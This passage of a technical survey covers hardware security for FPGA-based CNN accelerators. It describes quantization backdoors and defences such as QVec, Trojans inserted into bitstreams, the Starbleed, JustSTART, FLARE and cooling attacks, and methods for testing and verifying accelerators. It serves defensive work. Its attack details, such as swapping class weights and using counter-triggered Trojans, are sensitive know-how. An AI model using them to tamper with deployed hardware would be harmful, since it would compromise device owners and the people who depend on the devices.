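Yang and colleagues propose a defence called QVec, which pushes each weight in the opposite direction from its rounding error before quantizing again. At full strength, QVec moves a weight of 0.151 to 0.102, which rounds to 0.1 instead of 0.2. A weight of 0.11 moves only to 0.12 and still rounds to 0.1. QVec mainly changes the rounded values of weights close to a rounding boundary. Yang and colleagues compare QVec with two earlier defences, EFRAP and LAC, which modify the quantization process. The table gives the percentage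 of triggered images on which one of their two test attacks succeeded.

| Network and images | Bits | No defence | EFRAP | LAC | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 98.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 96.6% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 97.3% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 9.3% |
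| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 98.0% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 36.7% | 12.9% |

In these tests, the backdoor was always harder to remove at 4 bits than at 8, possibly because larger steps give the attacker more room to move each weight. The other attack didn't show the same consistent pattern, though. At 4 bits, the older defences did better than QVec in two of the three cases, although the paper describes QVec's results as consistent. QVec's strength is also set partly by measuring the attack's success on triggered images when they are available, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

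A network may also contain a backdoor that the person who trained it didn't put there. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack in which the quantization tool inserts a backdoor by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. The original network stays clean, so retraining it or buying it from a better source wouldn't help. Yang and colleagues say that QVec doesn't cover this case.

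Networks trained in Brevitas for FINN are less exposed to backdoors that depend on a later rounding step, because Brevitas already rounds the weights during training and testing. An owner who downloads a full-precision network and then quantizes it is at greater risk.

### Checking the quantized network

The owner should hash the integer parameters as soon as quantization finishes. The hash should cover the weights, scales, biases, thresholds, activation tables and every bit width, in an order that doesn't depend on the folding. For FINN, this includes the annotations that give the true widths, and the owner needs another hash after streamlining merges the scales into the thresholds. For a DPU, it is safer to hash the whole compiled file, since the scales are among the instructions.

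A hash only shows that the numbers haven't changed since the owner recorded it. To check the quantization, the owner can repeat it with an independently obtained copy of the tool, using the same settings and sample images, and compare the results. If the tool is supposed to round to the nearest integer, any weight that it rounded the other way needs an explanation. Some tools legitimately round the other way to preserve accuracy, so for those the owner can only compare the results.

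The owner should then test the quantized network itself, using the same integer arithmetic as the chip. Accuracy on clean images won't reveal a backdoor, and scanning tools may not either. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five defences on networks with ordinary backdoors. Only one, Neural Cleanse, detected them at full precision, and it failed after 8-bit quantization even though the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. An owner who has both versions should therefore scan the original for ordinary backdoors, which quantization can hide from the scanner, and the quantized one for backdoors that appear only after quantization.

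Finally, the owner can check whether each stored value is plausible. The middle column below lists output counts for the second convolution, which has 64 channels of 784 values.

| Stored value | Outputs that one change can affect | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 784 | It is within the range the quantizer can produce |
| Bias | 784 | It doesn't exceed the layer's highest possible total |
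| Threshold | 784 | It is within the range of possible totals, and each channel's thresholds are in rising order |
| Scale shared by the layer | 50,176 | It matches the value recalculated from the original weights |
| Activation table entry | Any value that falls in its interval | It matches the function, rounded to the table's format |
| Accumulator width | Any total that is too large for it | It is at least as wide as the weights and inputs require |

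A value that fails one of these checks hasn't always been tampered with. Umuroglu and colleagues found that clean networks can also contain channels with constant outputs. But the owner can investigate a few exceptions by hand.

The checks are stricter for a network trained with A2Q, Colbert and colleagues' method of capping the sum of each filter's weight magnitudes. If the cap is 127, as in the earlier example, flipping the top bit of a zero weight changes it to −128, which alone exceeds the cap. In an ordinary 8-bit layer, a weight changed from 25 to −103 is still within the allowed range, so only the hash or a comparison with the original integers would reveal the change.

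## Protecting the bitstream and later reconfiguration

The bitstream determines which circuit an FPGA runs, so anyone who can change that file after the owner's checks, or load a different one later, controls the circuit. Hashing every parameter of the quantized network and compiling it twice to compare the results would not reveal this tampering, because the FPGA does not load the files those checks examine.

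*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2021) describes the usual ways to access a bitstream. An attacker can read out the memory that stores it, tap the wires while the FPGA starts, or take over a microcontroller that keeps the bitstream in its own software. If that microcontroller is on a network, the attacker can do this remotely.

### What a bitstream contains

A bitstream contains commands as well as a circuit. In AMD's 7-Series, the family the PYNQ-Z1's logic is based on, it is a sequence of 32-bit words. The header contains commands for the configuration engine, a small fixed circuit that loads the design. A long block then sets the LUTs, wiring and memories, and a footer ends the file and starts the circuit. AMD documents most of the header but not the long block.

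The bitstream file usually includes a checksum, called a CRC, which catches transmission errors. It doesn't stop a deliberate change, because anyone who edits the file can recalculate the CRC.

Researchers have decoded much of the undocumented block. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, describes how they turn a bitstream back into a netlist by recovering the logic elements first and then the wiring. Some doubts remain; for example, it may be impossible to tell an unused component from one in its default configuration. This is a bigger problem for an auditor than for an attacker, because an auditor who wants to rule out any addition has to decode the whole file correctly, while an attacker only has to understand the part they want to change.

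### Adding a circuit to a finished bitstream

In *Patching FPGAs*, Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) merged new circuits into finished 7-Series bitstreams without fully reverse engineering them. They targeted OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with a processor and an AES encryption unit, running on an Artix-7 FPGA. Their software used Project X-Ray's incomplete database to find unused parts of the FPGA, put the new circuit there, and changed only the bits that circuit needed. Anything they hadn't decoded stayed as it was, and the original signals kept their routes and therefore their timing.

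They built four additions, and OpenTitan kept working with each of them.

| Added circuit | Extra LUTs | Bits changed | Time to place, route and merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder that copies internal signals, including the AES key, to a debugging port | 34 | 8,541 | 108 seconds |
| Switch that replaces one encrypted message block with the secret key, encrypted for the attacker | 257 | 23,601 | 265 seconds |
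| Replacement of individual processor instructions | 36 | 4,700 | 83 seconds |
| Replacement of a whole sequence of instructions | 412 | 32,715 | 502 seconds |

OpenTitan takes up 51,756 LUTs, so even the largest addition made it less than 1% bigger. That addition changed about 4 kilobytes of a 9.3-megabyte file. The times don't include designing and synthesizing each circuit. Puschner and colleagues also had OpenTitan's source code, which helped them find the right signals. They assumed the attacker had already got past any encryption.

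They didn't try this on a neural network, but most of it should work on one. The addition in *FINN-Tro*, which uses a counter and changes the logits, is the same kind of circuit as these four. FINN's templates are public, so an attacker could build a similar accelerator to learn what its last layer looks like. A full chip would make the circuit harder to insert. Puschner and colleagues ran into occupied cells and a shortage of free wiring, and a CNN accelerator folded to fill a small FPGA leaves less room than OpenTitan did.

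If a CNN's weights are in BRAM, an attacker can also change them in the bitstream, which needs no free space because it adds no LUTs or wires. In the CIFAR-10 network, the last layer has 512 binary weights for each class. Exchanging the weights of two classes would swap their logits on every image. If the two sets differ in half their positions, the exchange changes 512 bits, about a ninth as many as the smallest of the four additions. The attacker would need to know how the folding arranges the weights in memory. Such a change has no trigger, so an accuracy test on the running board would probably catch it, unless the test ended before the attacker made the change.

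Weights wired into LUTs are harder to change in a controlled way, because the compiler may have merged several of them into one truth table. Random changes are easier, and Puschner and colleagues cite attacks that altered LUTs and BRAMs at random until an encryption circuit leaked its key. In a CNN, random changes would mostly lower accuracy.

Puschner and colleagues suggest filling the unused parts of the FPGA with dummy logic to leave no room for an added circuit. This wouldn't protect weights in BRAM, and they note that generating such filler without disturbing the design is still difficult. They also consider self-tests, but an attacker who can edit the bitstream can turn those off. This leaves encryption and authentication as the main defence.

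### Encryption, authentication and their first big failure

Encryption keeps others from reading a bitstream. Authentication matters more to an owner worried about tampering, because it lets the chip reject a bitstream that somebody has changed.

According to AMD's *Vitis Unified Software Platform Documentation* (2023), the 7-Series combines AES-256 encryption with an HMAC, a checksum that depends on a secret key. The owner stores the AES key on the chip, either in a small battery-backed memory or in fuses, which can't be changed back once programmed.

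Ender, Moradi and Paar broke both the encryption and the authentication on all 7-Series FPGAs with an attack now known as Starbleed, which uses two design flaws. First, the configuration engine executes commands in the decrypted header before it has checked the HMAC. They could therefore alter an encrypted bitstream to make the chip decrypt it and put the result, one 32-bit word at a time, in a register they could read. Recovering the bitstream of one mid-sized chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes. Second, the HMAC key is inside the encrypted file, so once they could decrypt the file, they could also create a new one that the chip would accept as genuine.

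The attack needs only a connection to a configuration port, not laboratory equipment. It also works on the older Virtex-6, though two bits of every word stay hidden. Xilinx confirmed the problem in September 2019, one day after hearing of it, and said that fixing it would require changing the silicon. The 7-Series brought in about 35% of Xilinx's revenue in 2018, and FPGAs can stay in use for decades, so many vulnerable chips are probably still running.

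The Zynq-7000 family, which includes the PYNQ-Z1's chip, can also check a public-key signature, which the plain 7-Series can't. The owner signs the file with a private key that never leaves the company. The chip needs only the matching public key, so reading out everything on the chip would not let anyone sign a new file.

### What changed in newer chips

The next generations, UltraScale and UltraScale+, instead use AES-GCM, a form of AES with built-in authentication. They also check the bitstream in blocks of eight words. Ender, Moradi and Paar couldn't mount their attack on these chips. Owners can use AES-GCM alone, an RSA signature alone, or encryption and a signature together, and can program fuses that make the chip reject anything else.

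One of these combinations also failed. In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) fuzzed a chip with slightly altered bitstreams that had invalid RSA signatures. After 17 hours and 32,768 attempts, two had started because the chip accepted a start command without completing the signature check. The flaw affects all UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs, and again nobody can patch it. An attacker can use it to load a bitstream with a Trojan, even if the owner has programmed the fuse that requires a signature.

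The attack works only with unencrypted bitstreams, so a different fuse, the one that forces encryption, stops it. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) describes the vulnerable setting as RSA authentication without enforced encryption and advises owners to program that fuse. It adds that owners who don't mind others reading the design don't need to take special care of the encryption key. That advice is safe only if the chip also requires a signature, because with AES-GCM alone, anyone who has the key can produce a bitstream that the chip will accept. Ender, Hahn and colleagues recommend using fuses to enforce both encryption and signatures.

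Bitstream protection is easy to get wrong. A company that publishes its design has no obvious reason to encrypt it, and AMD's own guidance had discussed signing unencrypted bitstreams. According to AMD's *Developing Tamper-Resistant Designs with UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs* (2025), protecting against power measurements also requires key rolling, which changes the key partway through the file, and one of two other countermeasures, which can't both be turned on at once.

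### The position in 2025 and 2026

The weaknesses that AMD and academic researchers have disclosed since 2025 mostly require an attacker to have the chip in a laboratory. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* (2025) concerns large FPGAs made of several pieces of silicon in one package. Someone who takes the package apart can read the unencrypted configuration from the connections between the pieces. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) reports that researchers could recover the contents of encrypted 7-Series bitstreams by optically probing the back of the chip. AMD considers such attacks outside the threat model for the 7-Series and recommends locking up equipment that contains these chips.

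Another group of attacks freezes the chip. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes how a sudden drop in supply voltage stops all switching but preserves the contents of registers and memories, giving the attacker unlimited time to read them. AMD believes Artix-7 and Kintex-7 chips are affected. In December 2025 it was still investigating UltraScale, UltraScale+ and its newer Versal chips. AMD suggested adding a circuit that detects a stopped clock and immediately erases secrets. The researchers who found the problem had tested this defense successfully.

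Less than a year after that remedy was proposed, Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Chypothermia* that cooling chips with liquid nitrogen disabled their clocks and sensors but left the stored data intact. They tested a Spartan-7, a Zynq UltraScale+ and a PolarFire chip from another vendor, Microchip. They also got past the clock sensor proposed against the earlier attack by combining milder cooling with a voltage drop. As a countermeasure, they built a sensor that heats itself. Two months later, *NonSense* (2026) also questioned the security of FPGA anti-tamper sensors.

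Khojasteh Dana and colleagues point out that a stolen decryption key could let an attacker tamper with a bitstream, and that the damage spreads if many devices share the key. The risk is serious where one secret key both decrypts and authenticates the file. If the chip also requires a valid signature, the thief can read the design but can't sign a modified version. An owner who mainly fears tampering should therefore choose a signature, with enforced encryption where *JustSTART* makes it necessary, and give each device its own encryption key.

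| Chip family | Built-in protection | Published weaknesses | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-Series FPGAs | AES-256 with HMAC | Starbleed, through a configuration port; optical probing; voltage drop | Restrict access to the port and the board, or replace the chip |
| Zynq-7000 | The same, plus a signature check | Optical probing, in principle, if the design decrypts bitstreams in its own logic | Turn on the signature check |
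| UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs | AES-GCM, an RSA signature, or encryption with a signature | JustSTART, if encryption isn't enforced; opened multi-piece packages | Enforce both protections with fuses |
| Zynq UltraScale+ | Boot with encryption only, or with a signature | Altered boot header in encryption-only mode; cooling that disables sensors | Use the signed boot mode |

In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) conclude that owners have to assess FPGA security platform by platform. They also warn that an attacker can shut down a heart monitor or a satellite by deliberately triggering its automatic response to tampering.

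Even a perfect signature check accepts whatever the owner signed, including a bitstream that an altered compiler produced. It also accepts an old version with a known fault unless the device blocks rollback to earlier versions. As Oesch and colleagues point out, encrypting the bitstream doesn't protect weights that the accelerator loads separately from external memory. Those weights need their own signature, which the device must check before each load.

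### Changing part of the circuit while it runs

Partial reconfiguration replaces part of an FPGA's circuit while the rest keeps working. The designer sets aside regions of the chip, and a partial bitstream replaces the circuit in one of them. A CNN too large for the chip could run as two halves, loaded in turn into the same region, or a camera could switch between a daytime and a night-time network. An overlay such as the DPU can change networks without partial reconfiguration.

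A circuit called a reconfiguration manager often handles the swaps. It fetches the partial bitstream and passes it to the internal configuration access port (ICAP), which lets a design rewrite parts of the chip it runs on.

The ICAP has few protections of its own. Chip designers treat it as trusted because it has no direct connection to the outside. Ender, Hahn and colleagues note that a design can use it to read back the chip's configuration even if the chip was configured from an encrypted bitstream. According to AMD documentation they cite, a chip that uses RSA authentication can be partially reconfigured only through the ICAP, with files that are neither encrypted nor authenticated. The signature check at start-up therefore doesn't cover logic loaded later. The owner has to make the design verify each partial bitstream before passing it to the ICAP.

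An attacker can use the port to get a Trojan past inspection. Puschner and colleagues cite work by Albartus and others in which an innocent-looking design includes access to the ICAP and assembles its Trojan only after it is running, so the bitstream an auditor examines contains no finished Trojan. An accelerator that never changes its circuit has no reason to include an ICAP, and an auditor who finds one should ask what it is for.

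Swapping also creates more opportunities for tampering. A fixed accelerator loads its circuit once, at start-up, while one that swaps halves every ten seconds loads 8,640 partial bitstreams a day. Each time, someone could alter the file in storage, in the board's main memory or in the manager's buffer, or send it to the wrong region. They could also substitute a different file with a valid signature, such as the second half of last year's network. The manager should therefore check the signature and confirm that the file is the right version for its region.

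Owners who write their own decryption circuit for partial bitstreams also risk exposing the design to optical probing, though this attack doesn't change the design. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) reports that a researcher with the right equipment could read decrypted data as it crossed the ICAP of an Artix-7. AMD believes Zynq-7000 chips are exposed in the same way if they decrypt bitstreams in the programmable logic.

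### Sending a circuit to the wrong region

Cloud companies can rent out regions of one FPGA to several customers at once. The regions are logically separate, but they share a power supply. *FLARE* (Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues, 2025) showed that one customer can exploit the shared supply to make another customer's new circuit overwrite a third customer's.

A partial bitstream includes the address of the region it configures. In FLARE, the attacker's region contains circuits that waste power. They switch on briefly while the manager is loading the address for another customer's circuit. This disturbs the supply voltage and changes the address, so the manager writes that circuit to the wrong place. The attacker can time the attack because every customer can see the manager's status. The damage lasts until someone fully reconfigures the chip.

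Chaudhuri and colleagues tested FLARE on a PYNQ-Z1 with the open-source manager CoRQ. They attacked two designs 10,000 times each, one with 1,000 adders and the other with two AES units. In the first design, the attack regularly produced wrong sums, although in some runs it damaged only the circuits that reported errors. In the second, one AES unit gave wrong results consistently after five attempts, while the other was never affected. They attribute the difference mainly to where the units sat on the chip.

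FLARE takes about 200 microseconds, compared with 40 milliseconds for an earlier attack that corrupted the bitstream's data. The CRC always caught the earlier attack but missed FLARE, because it checks the data but not whether the data went to the right region. Monitors designed to detect long periods of unusual power use may also miss such a short disturbance.

Chaudhuri and colleagues expect the method to work on other FPGAs and managers, but they tested only one of each. The power-wasting circuits took up 22% to 30% of the chip's LUTs, which a cloud provider could notice before loading them. Most importantly for a CNN, the attacker doesn't choose what the overwritten region will compute, so a layer replaced by part of someone else's circuit would probably produce nonsense rather than a subtle preference for one class. An owner could detect that by running a few images with known logits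 after every reconfiguration on the chip, including reconfigurations by other customers. If the provider allows it, reading back the region and comparing it with a clean copy would be more thorough.

### Screening a bitstream before loading it

Stahle-Smith and colleagues designed BLADEI, a screening tool for customers who receive a bitstream without a clean copy to compare it with. It examines the file's raw bytes before the chip loads it and doesn't need the source code or a netlist.

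BLADEI uses a classifier to label a bitstream as clean or malicious. The classifier combines patterns that a small neural network finds in a 4,096-byte segment with 278 separately calculated statistics, including how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs.

Stahle-Smith and colleagues trained and tested BLADEI on 1,383 bitstreams for the PYNQ-Z1. It reached an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1, a measure that drops if the tool misses Trojans or raises false alarms. In the test set, it caught 127 malicious bitstreams and missed 7.

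False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. The test set was a fifth of the collection, or about 277 files, so about 143 of them were clean. If the tool's average accuracy of 91% applies to this set, it made about 25 mistakes, and around 18 of those were false alarms, or one for every eight clean files. At that rate, a company that received a thousand bitstreams, one of them tampered with, would have to investigate about 125 clean ones.

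The score may also overstate how well BLADEI would do on an unfamiliar design. All 1,383 files come from 23 benchmark designs, which Stahle-Smith and colleagues placed and routed in many ways. They don't report keeping all variants of a design together when they split the files into training and test sets. If variants of one design were in both sets, BLADEI could score well by recognizing files similar to those it had already seen. Two of their results fit this explanation. A simple method that labels each file according to the most similar training files was 90% accurate, almost as good as BLADEI. The byte statistics also identified a design's family almost perfectly. Testing on designs left out of training would show how well BLADEI handles unfamiliar ones.

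The seven design families include encryption units, small processors and standard test circuits, but no CNN accelerators. Changed weights would be especially hard to detect with BLADEI. The exchange of two classes' weights described above alters at most 512 bytes of a 3.86-megabyte file, so the byte statistics would barely change. The 4,096-byte segment covers only about 0.1% of the file and would probably miss the change. Stahle-Smith and colleagues also leave deliberate evasion to future work, including changes that adjust the statistics without affecting the circuit. Encrypted bytes look random, so the tool has to run before encryption or after decryption.

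Speed is the other obstacle. Screening one bitstream takes 16.4 seconds on the PYNQ-Z1's processor, including about 15 seconds to calculate the statistics. Stahle-Smith and colleagues propose a circuit that would calculate them while the file is being transferred. At one byte per clock cycle and 100 MHz, this would take 38.6 milliseconds for a file of average size, and they estimate about 46 milliseconds for a version made with HLS. They haven't yet built the complete system. The classifier would still need 1.4 seconds on the processor, so the whole check would take about 1.5 seconds. This delay is acceptable at start-up, but too long for an accelerator that swaps layers many times a minute, unless it screens each partial bitstream once and then checks only its hash.

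## Testing and proving that the hardware computes the intended network

BLADEI checks a bitstream's bytes. An owner who has the quantized network can instead test the circuit's behaviour by running the same images through the network in software and through the hardware and comparing every output bit. This can expose a Trojan no matter which file it came from, if a test image triggers it and the change reaches an output the owner compares.

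### The comparisons, in order

The owner starts by running a large set of images through the quantized model and saving the logits as a reference. This run should use integers or 64-bit floating point, because a reference computed in 32-bit floating point could disagree with a correct circuit. The 32-bit format can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, and a sum in an 8-bit version of the CIFAR-10 network's second convolution can reach 18.8 million.

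Next, the owner compiles the generated C++ as ordinary software and compares its logits with the saved ones. With hls4ml, this takes one line of Python. The introductory guide to HGQ2, the newer version of the HGQ training library, shows how to count the output values that differ between the trained and converted models.

FINN's own C++ check finishes before FINN generates the C++ that will become hardware, so the owner has to test that code. The test program should send thousands of images through a layer in a single run, because restarting the program for each image would reset any counter.

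The second comparison, between the C++ and the RTL, uses co-simulation. In AMD's tool, the C test program has to check the RTL's outputs and return zero if they are correct, so one that returns zero without checking anything will pass even if the outputs are wrong. An auditor who doesn't trust the copy of hls4ml that generated the test program should write their own test program.

According to AMD's *HLS Simulation* (2023), co-simulation covers a single HLS kernel, the function that the HLS compiler turns into one block. Each C++ layer in a FINN design is a separate kernel, so the owner also needs to simulate the Verilog of all the layers connected together. If the result is wrong, a FINN setting that is off by default can help locate the first layer that differs by saving all intermediate values.

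RTL simulation is slow. The CIFAR-10 accelerator in *FINN-Tro* takes about 50,000 clock cycles per image. If a simulator ran 10,000 cycles a second, 1,000 images would take about 84 minutes and a million would take 58 days. The owner can test a single layer on more images by simulating it alone. The last layer, which Ahmed and colleagues altered, is much smaller than the whole circuit and works for only 5,120 cycles per image in the folding example given earlier.

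Finally, the owner compares the RTL with the running board. The board is fast enough to process far more images than the simulator, and the owner can check its outputs for the extra images against the logits saved from the quantized model. The test should use the exact bitstream that will be deployed.

A FINN classifier normally outputs only the chosen class, because the chip includes the Label Select block. The owner should leave that block out, so that the chip outputs all ten logits and the processor picks the highest. Adding a logit output only to a special test version would be less safe, because that version is a different circuit, and testing it could miss tampering in the deployed one.

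| Comparison | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized model and C++ | Errors or additions by FINN or hls4ml | Anything added later; delays, because C simulation has no clock |
| C++ and simulated RTL | Wrong results caused by the HLS compiler | Changes already in the C++; triggers that need more images than the simulator can process |
| Simulated RTL and board | Changes made during logic synthesis, placement or routing, or in the bitstream or driver | Changes already in the RTL, unless the owner also compares the board with the quantized model; triggers that no test image sets off |

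The owner of an overlay such as the DPU can make only the last comparison, using the quantized model as the reference, because the supplier encrypts the RTL. Engineers might not test the engine itself at all. According to *Verification of Inferencing Algorithm Accelerators*, a conference presentation, engineers who use a ready-made accelerator check that it is connected properly and that the network runs on it, but they assume that the block itself is correct.

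None of these tests should reset the circuit between images. A clean classifier does not need to store anything about earlier images, so the same image should always produce the same logits. An owner can therefore look for counters without a reference by running one set of images many times and checking whether the outputs change. This works even for a customer who received only a bitstream.

Comparing repeated passes can miss a Trojan if the images are always in the same order. A Trojan that acts on every fifth image would affect the same 200 images in every pass through a set of 1,000, so each image's output would be the same every time. Shuffling the images before each pass avoids this.

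### When exact agreement is guaranteed

Some accelerators differ from their models for reasons other than tampering, so the owner needs to know in advance whether to expect an exact match. With hls4ml, the owner can expect an exact match for any model trained with HGQ. Fast Machine Learning's *High Granularity Quantization (HGQ2)*, part of the hls4ml documentation, advises users not to set the precision of these models by hand.

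Other fully quantized models should match too if hls4ml sets the precision of every value automatically. According to Fast Machine Learning's *Model-wise Precision Inference*, the model needs a quantizer immediately after its input. If the model contains an operation that this method doesn't support, hls4ml stops the conversion, which is safer than producing a slightly wrong circuit.

Without this automatic method, a user's settings can break the match between the circuit and the software reference. Schulte and colleagues explain that hls4ml normally stores an activation function such as the sigmoid as a table with an entry for each possible input. If the user chooses a smaller table, hls4ml drops the lowest bits of the input. A 12-bit input has 4,096 possible values, so in a table of 2,048 entries each pair of neighbouring values shares one output. The software reference has to use the same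 table, or it will disagree with an untampered circuit.

FINN's thresholds preserve the results exactly, but a FINN build can still be incorrect. FINN's guide warns that bugs or unsupported features can produce wrong models, and recommends turning on verification for new models. By default, FINN leaves activations wider than 8 bits unconverted and gives a warning.

The guarantees for hls4ml and FINN assume that the software has not been altered. If an altered copy produces a mismatch in a case where the guarantees rule one out, the owner has good reason to investigate.

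### How long a test has to be

Suppose a Trojan acts on a fraction $p$ of ordinary images and always changes the logits. The chance that $n$ random images all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The lowest trigger rate that Odetola and Hasan measured was 5 images in 200, which makes $p$ 2.5%. At that rate, a test of 200 images would have a 0.6% chance ($0.975^{200}$) of missing the Trojan. If the trigger instead occurs once in 10,000 images, the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would have a 37% chance of missing it. About 30,000 images would give a 95% chance of finding it.

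A 95% chance of setting off a Trojan at least once requires about $3/p$ test images, where $p$ is the fraction of such images that trigger it. An owner who has compared a million images without finding a difference can therefore be 95% confident that a Trojan would affect fewer than three in a million similar images. This bound does not cover images that an attacker has prepared. If the Trojan responds only to a mark that never appears in ordinary photographs, $p$ is practically zero, and no number of ordinary photographs would set it off.

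Random noise can activate some triggers that photographs don't. If a trigger is a 24-bit pattern at a fixed position in the image data, a random image has a one in 16.8 million chance of matching it. The owner would need about 50 million random images for a 95% chance of at least one match, which takes seven hours at 1,995 images a second. A 64-bit pattern would take far too long to find this way.

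A long test run matters more than varied images for exposing a trigger that depends on a counter. Ahmed and colleagues ran their digit network at 737,655 images a second and their CIFAR-10 network at 1,995, so a late trigger is much easier to reach on the digit network.

| When the trigger acts | Digit network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| At the millionth image | 1.4 seconds | 8.4 minutes |
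| When a 32-bit counter is full | 1.6 hours | 25 days |
| When a 40-bit counter is full | 17 days | 17 years |

An attacker can double the length of the necessary test by adding one flip-flop to the counter. The clean CIFAR-10 accelerator already uses 31,599 flip-flops, so the eight more needed to widen a 32-bit counter to 40 bits would be very hard to notice.

The owner can avoid this race by limiting how long the accelerator runs between reloads of the full bitstream. Each reload returns every flip-flop and memory block, including any counter, to its starting value. A camera that takes 30 images a second and reloads its FPGA once a day processes about 2.6 million images between reloads. The CIFAR-10 accelerator can process that many in a 22-minute test. If the test produces no errors, a Trojan that only counts images would never act during a normal day.

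This reasoning fails if the Trojan stores its count outside the FPGA, for example in the board's main memory. A Trojan could also count clock cycles instead of images. To rule that out, the owner would have to run the test for a whole day.

### Why an accuracy score finds less

An accuracy score combines thousands of results into one number and loses most of the evidence of tampering. The *FINN-Tro* variant that lowered the cat logit on every fifth image reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 0.90 percentage points, or 90 images in 10,000. It would have changed a logit on nearly all of the 2,000 images it acted on, but it would have changed the chosen class on only about 200 of them, the ones the network would otherwise have called cats, and some of those answers were already wrong.

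An accuracy drop of 0.90 percentage points can occur by chance when the model and the hardware are tested on different images. If an 84% accurate network classifies two different random sets of 10,000 images, the two scores typically differ by about half a percentage point. An owner who measured the model on one set and the hardware on the other therefore couldn't confidently attribute the drop to tampering. If a Trojan did cause it, comparing the logits exactly would probably reveal the Trojan within the first five images.

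Comparing two sets of logits exactly also doesn't require labelled images, unlike measuring accuracy. The owner can use footage from the camera, so it is easy to collect the hundreds of thousands of images that may be needed to set off a rare trigger.

Accuracy is still a common way to check a finished board. Fast Machine Learning's *Part 7c*, a tutorial for hls4ml, has users plot results from a PYNQ-Z2 board beside those from the software versions. It also imports a function that calculates accuracy. The board's outputs are already saved in a file, so one more line of code would compare them exactly with the software's outputs.

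### Searching the code for a trigger

A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits, so nobody can test all $2^{24{,}576}$ possible images. Other methods use the source code to look for a trigger or prove that there isn't one.

In *Detection of Hardware Trojans in SystemC HLS Designs via Coverage-guided Fuzzing*, Le, Große and colleagues compared several of these methods on 17 small designs, each with a known Trojan. The designs, which include encryption, sorting and image filtering, are written in SystemC, a C++ library for describing hardware. The test programs supplied with them ran every statement in most of the designs without triggering a Trojan.

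Le and colleagues adapted AFL, a widely used software fuzzer, to look for hardware Trojans. AFL saves any input that makes the program take a new path. Their version also repeats an input many times to make a longer one, which helps it reach triggers that depend on counters. It collects the constants in the source code and tries them as inputs, because a trigger often depends on one particular number.

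They compared the fuzzers with two functions of a commercial verification tool. Equivalence checking tests whether the design behaves the same as a clean version, and property checking tries to prove that a particular condition can never occur. Each method had up to two hours per design.

| Method | Trojans found, out of 17 | Time to find the one in the AES encryption design |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted fuzzer | 16 | 0.04 seconds |
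| Ordinary AFL | 12 | 15 minutes |
| Equivalence checking | 8 | 22 minutes |
| Property checking | 7 | 105 seconds |

Property checking did worst even though Le and colleagues told the commercial tool where each Trojan was and ran it on a faster computer than the fuzzers. The tool failed with internal errors on seven of the 17 designs, so the comparison partly measures how well that tool handled SystemC.

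Three of those seven designs were versions of a Sobel filter, which finds edges in an image using three-by-three filters and is the benchmark most like a convolutional layer. The adapted fuzzer found the Trojan in two of them in about a minute each, but took 69 minutes for the third. A convolution with 64 input grids and 64 filters requires far more computation per input, so fuzzing a whole CNN this way could be slow.

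This kind of search is easier in CNN code because most of the code consists of loops that run the same way for every image, so a few varied images should exercise nearly every path. If part of the last layer's C++ still hasn't run after a thousand images, the auditor should read it. This can reveal the payload of a Trojan whose counter is set to trigger it on the millionth image, without running that many. The method fails if the payload has no separate path through the code, as when it is written as a conditional assignment. Le and colleagues convert conditional assignments back into ordinary branches before measuring coverage, but they expect attackers to develop other disguises.

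### What a proof covers and what it leaves to trust

A complete proof that the circuit matches the quantized model would cover every image and every count, so the length of a test would no longer matter. Published tools are far from able to prove this for a CNN. The equivalence checker that Le and colleagues used succeeded on small programs such as a sorting routine, but ran out of time on one that compares two images. BLAST, too, has worked only on small and medium-sized programs.

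An engineer could simplify the task by proving one layer at a time. Within a layer, the processing elements are copies of one another, so a proof about one could be reused for the rest. The engineer would still have to prove that the queues and connections between them work, and that the circuit carries nothing over from one image to the next. A proof that starts each image from a freshly reset circuit would miss a counter for the same reason a test would.

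Equivalence checking also requires an untampered reference. For a CNN, this can be the quantized model if the checking tool can read it. The generated C++ isn't a safe substitute, because an altered copy of FINN may already have added something to it.

Vericert is a formally verified HLS compiler, but its proof covers only the translation from C to Verilog, so it would faithfully translate a Trojan that was already in the C code. The user also has to trust the software that checked the proof, the mathematical description of Verilog that the proof relies on, and every tool that handles the Verilog afterwards.

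With proof-carrying hardware, the supplier delivers a circuit together with a proof that it meets an agreed specification, and the customer runs a program that checks the proof. The supplier does most of the work, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The customer has to trust the checking program and the specification, but not the supplier or its design tools. For a CNN accelerator, the specification would have to describe the entire quantized network.

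A proof that applies to the bitstream can also cover changes made by the vendor's tools. Ahmed and colleagues cite 2019 work in which Ahmed and others used proof-carrying hardware against a Trojan hidden in a LUT by altered design software. In 2021, Ahmed and others published an attack that gets around this kind of check by manipulating the routing. The Trojan is disconnected from the rest of the circuit in the bitstream the customer verifies, and becomes connected only when the FPGA is programmed. Both papers concern FPGA circuits in general, not neural networks.

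### Programs that read RTL

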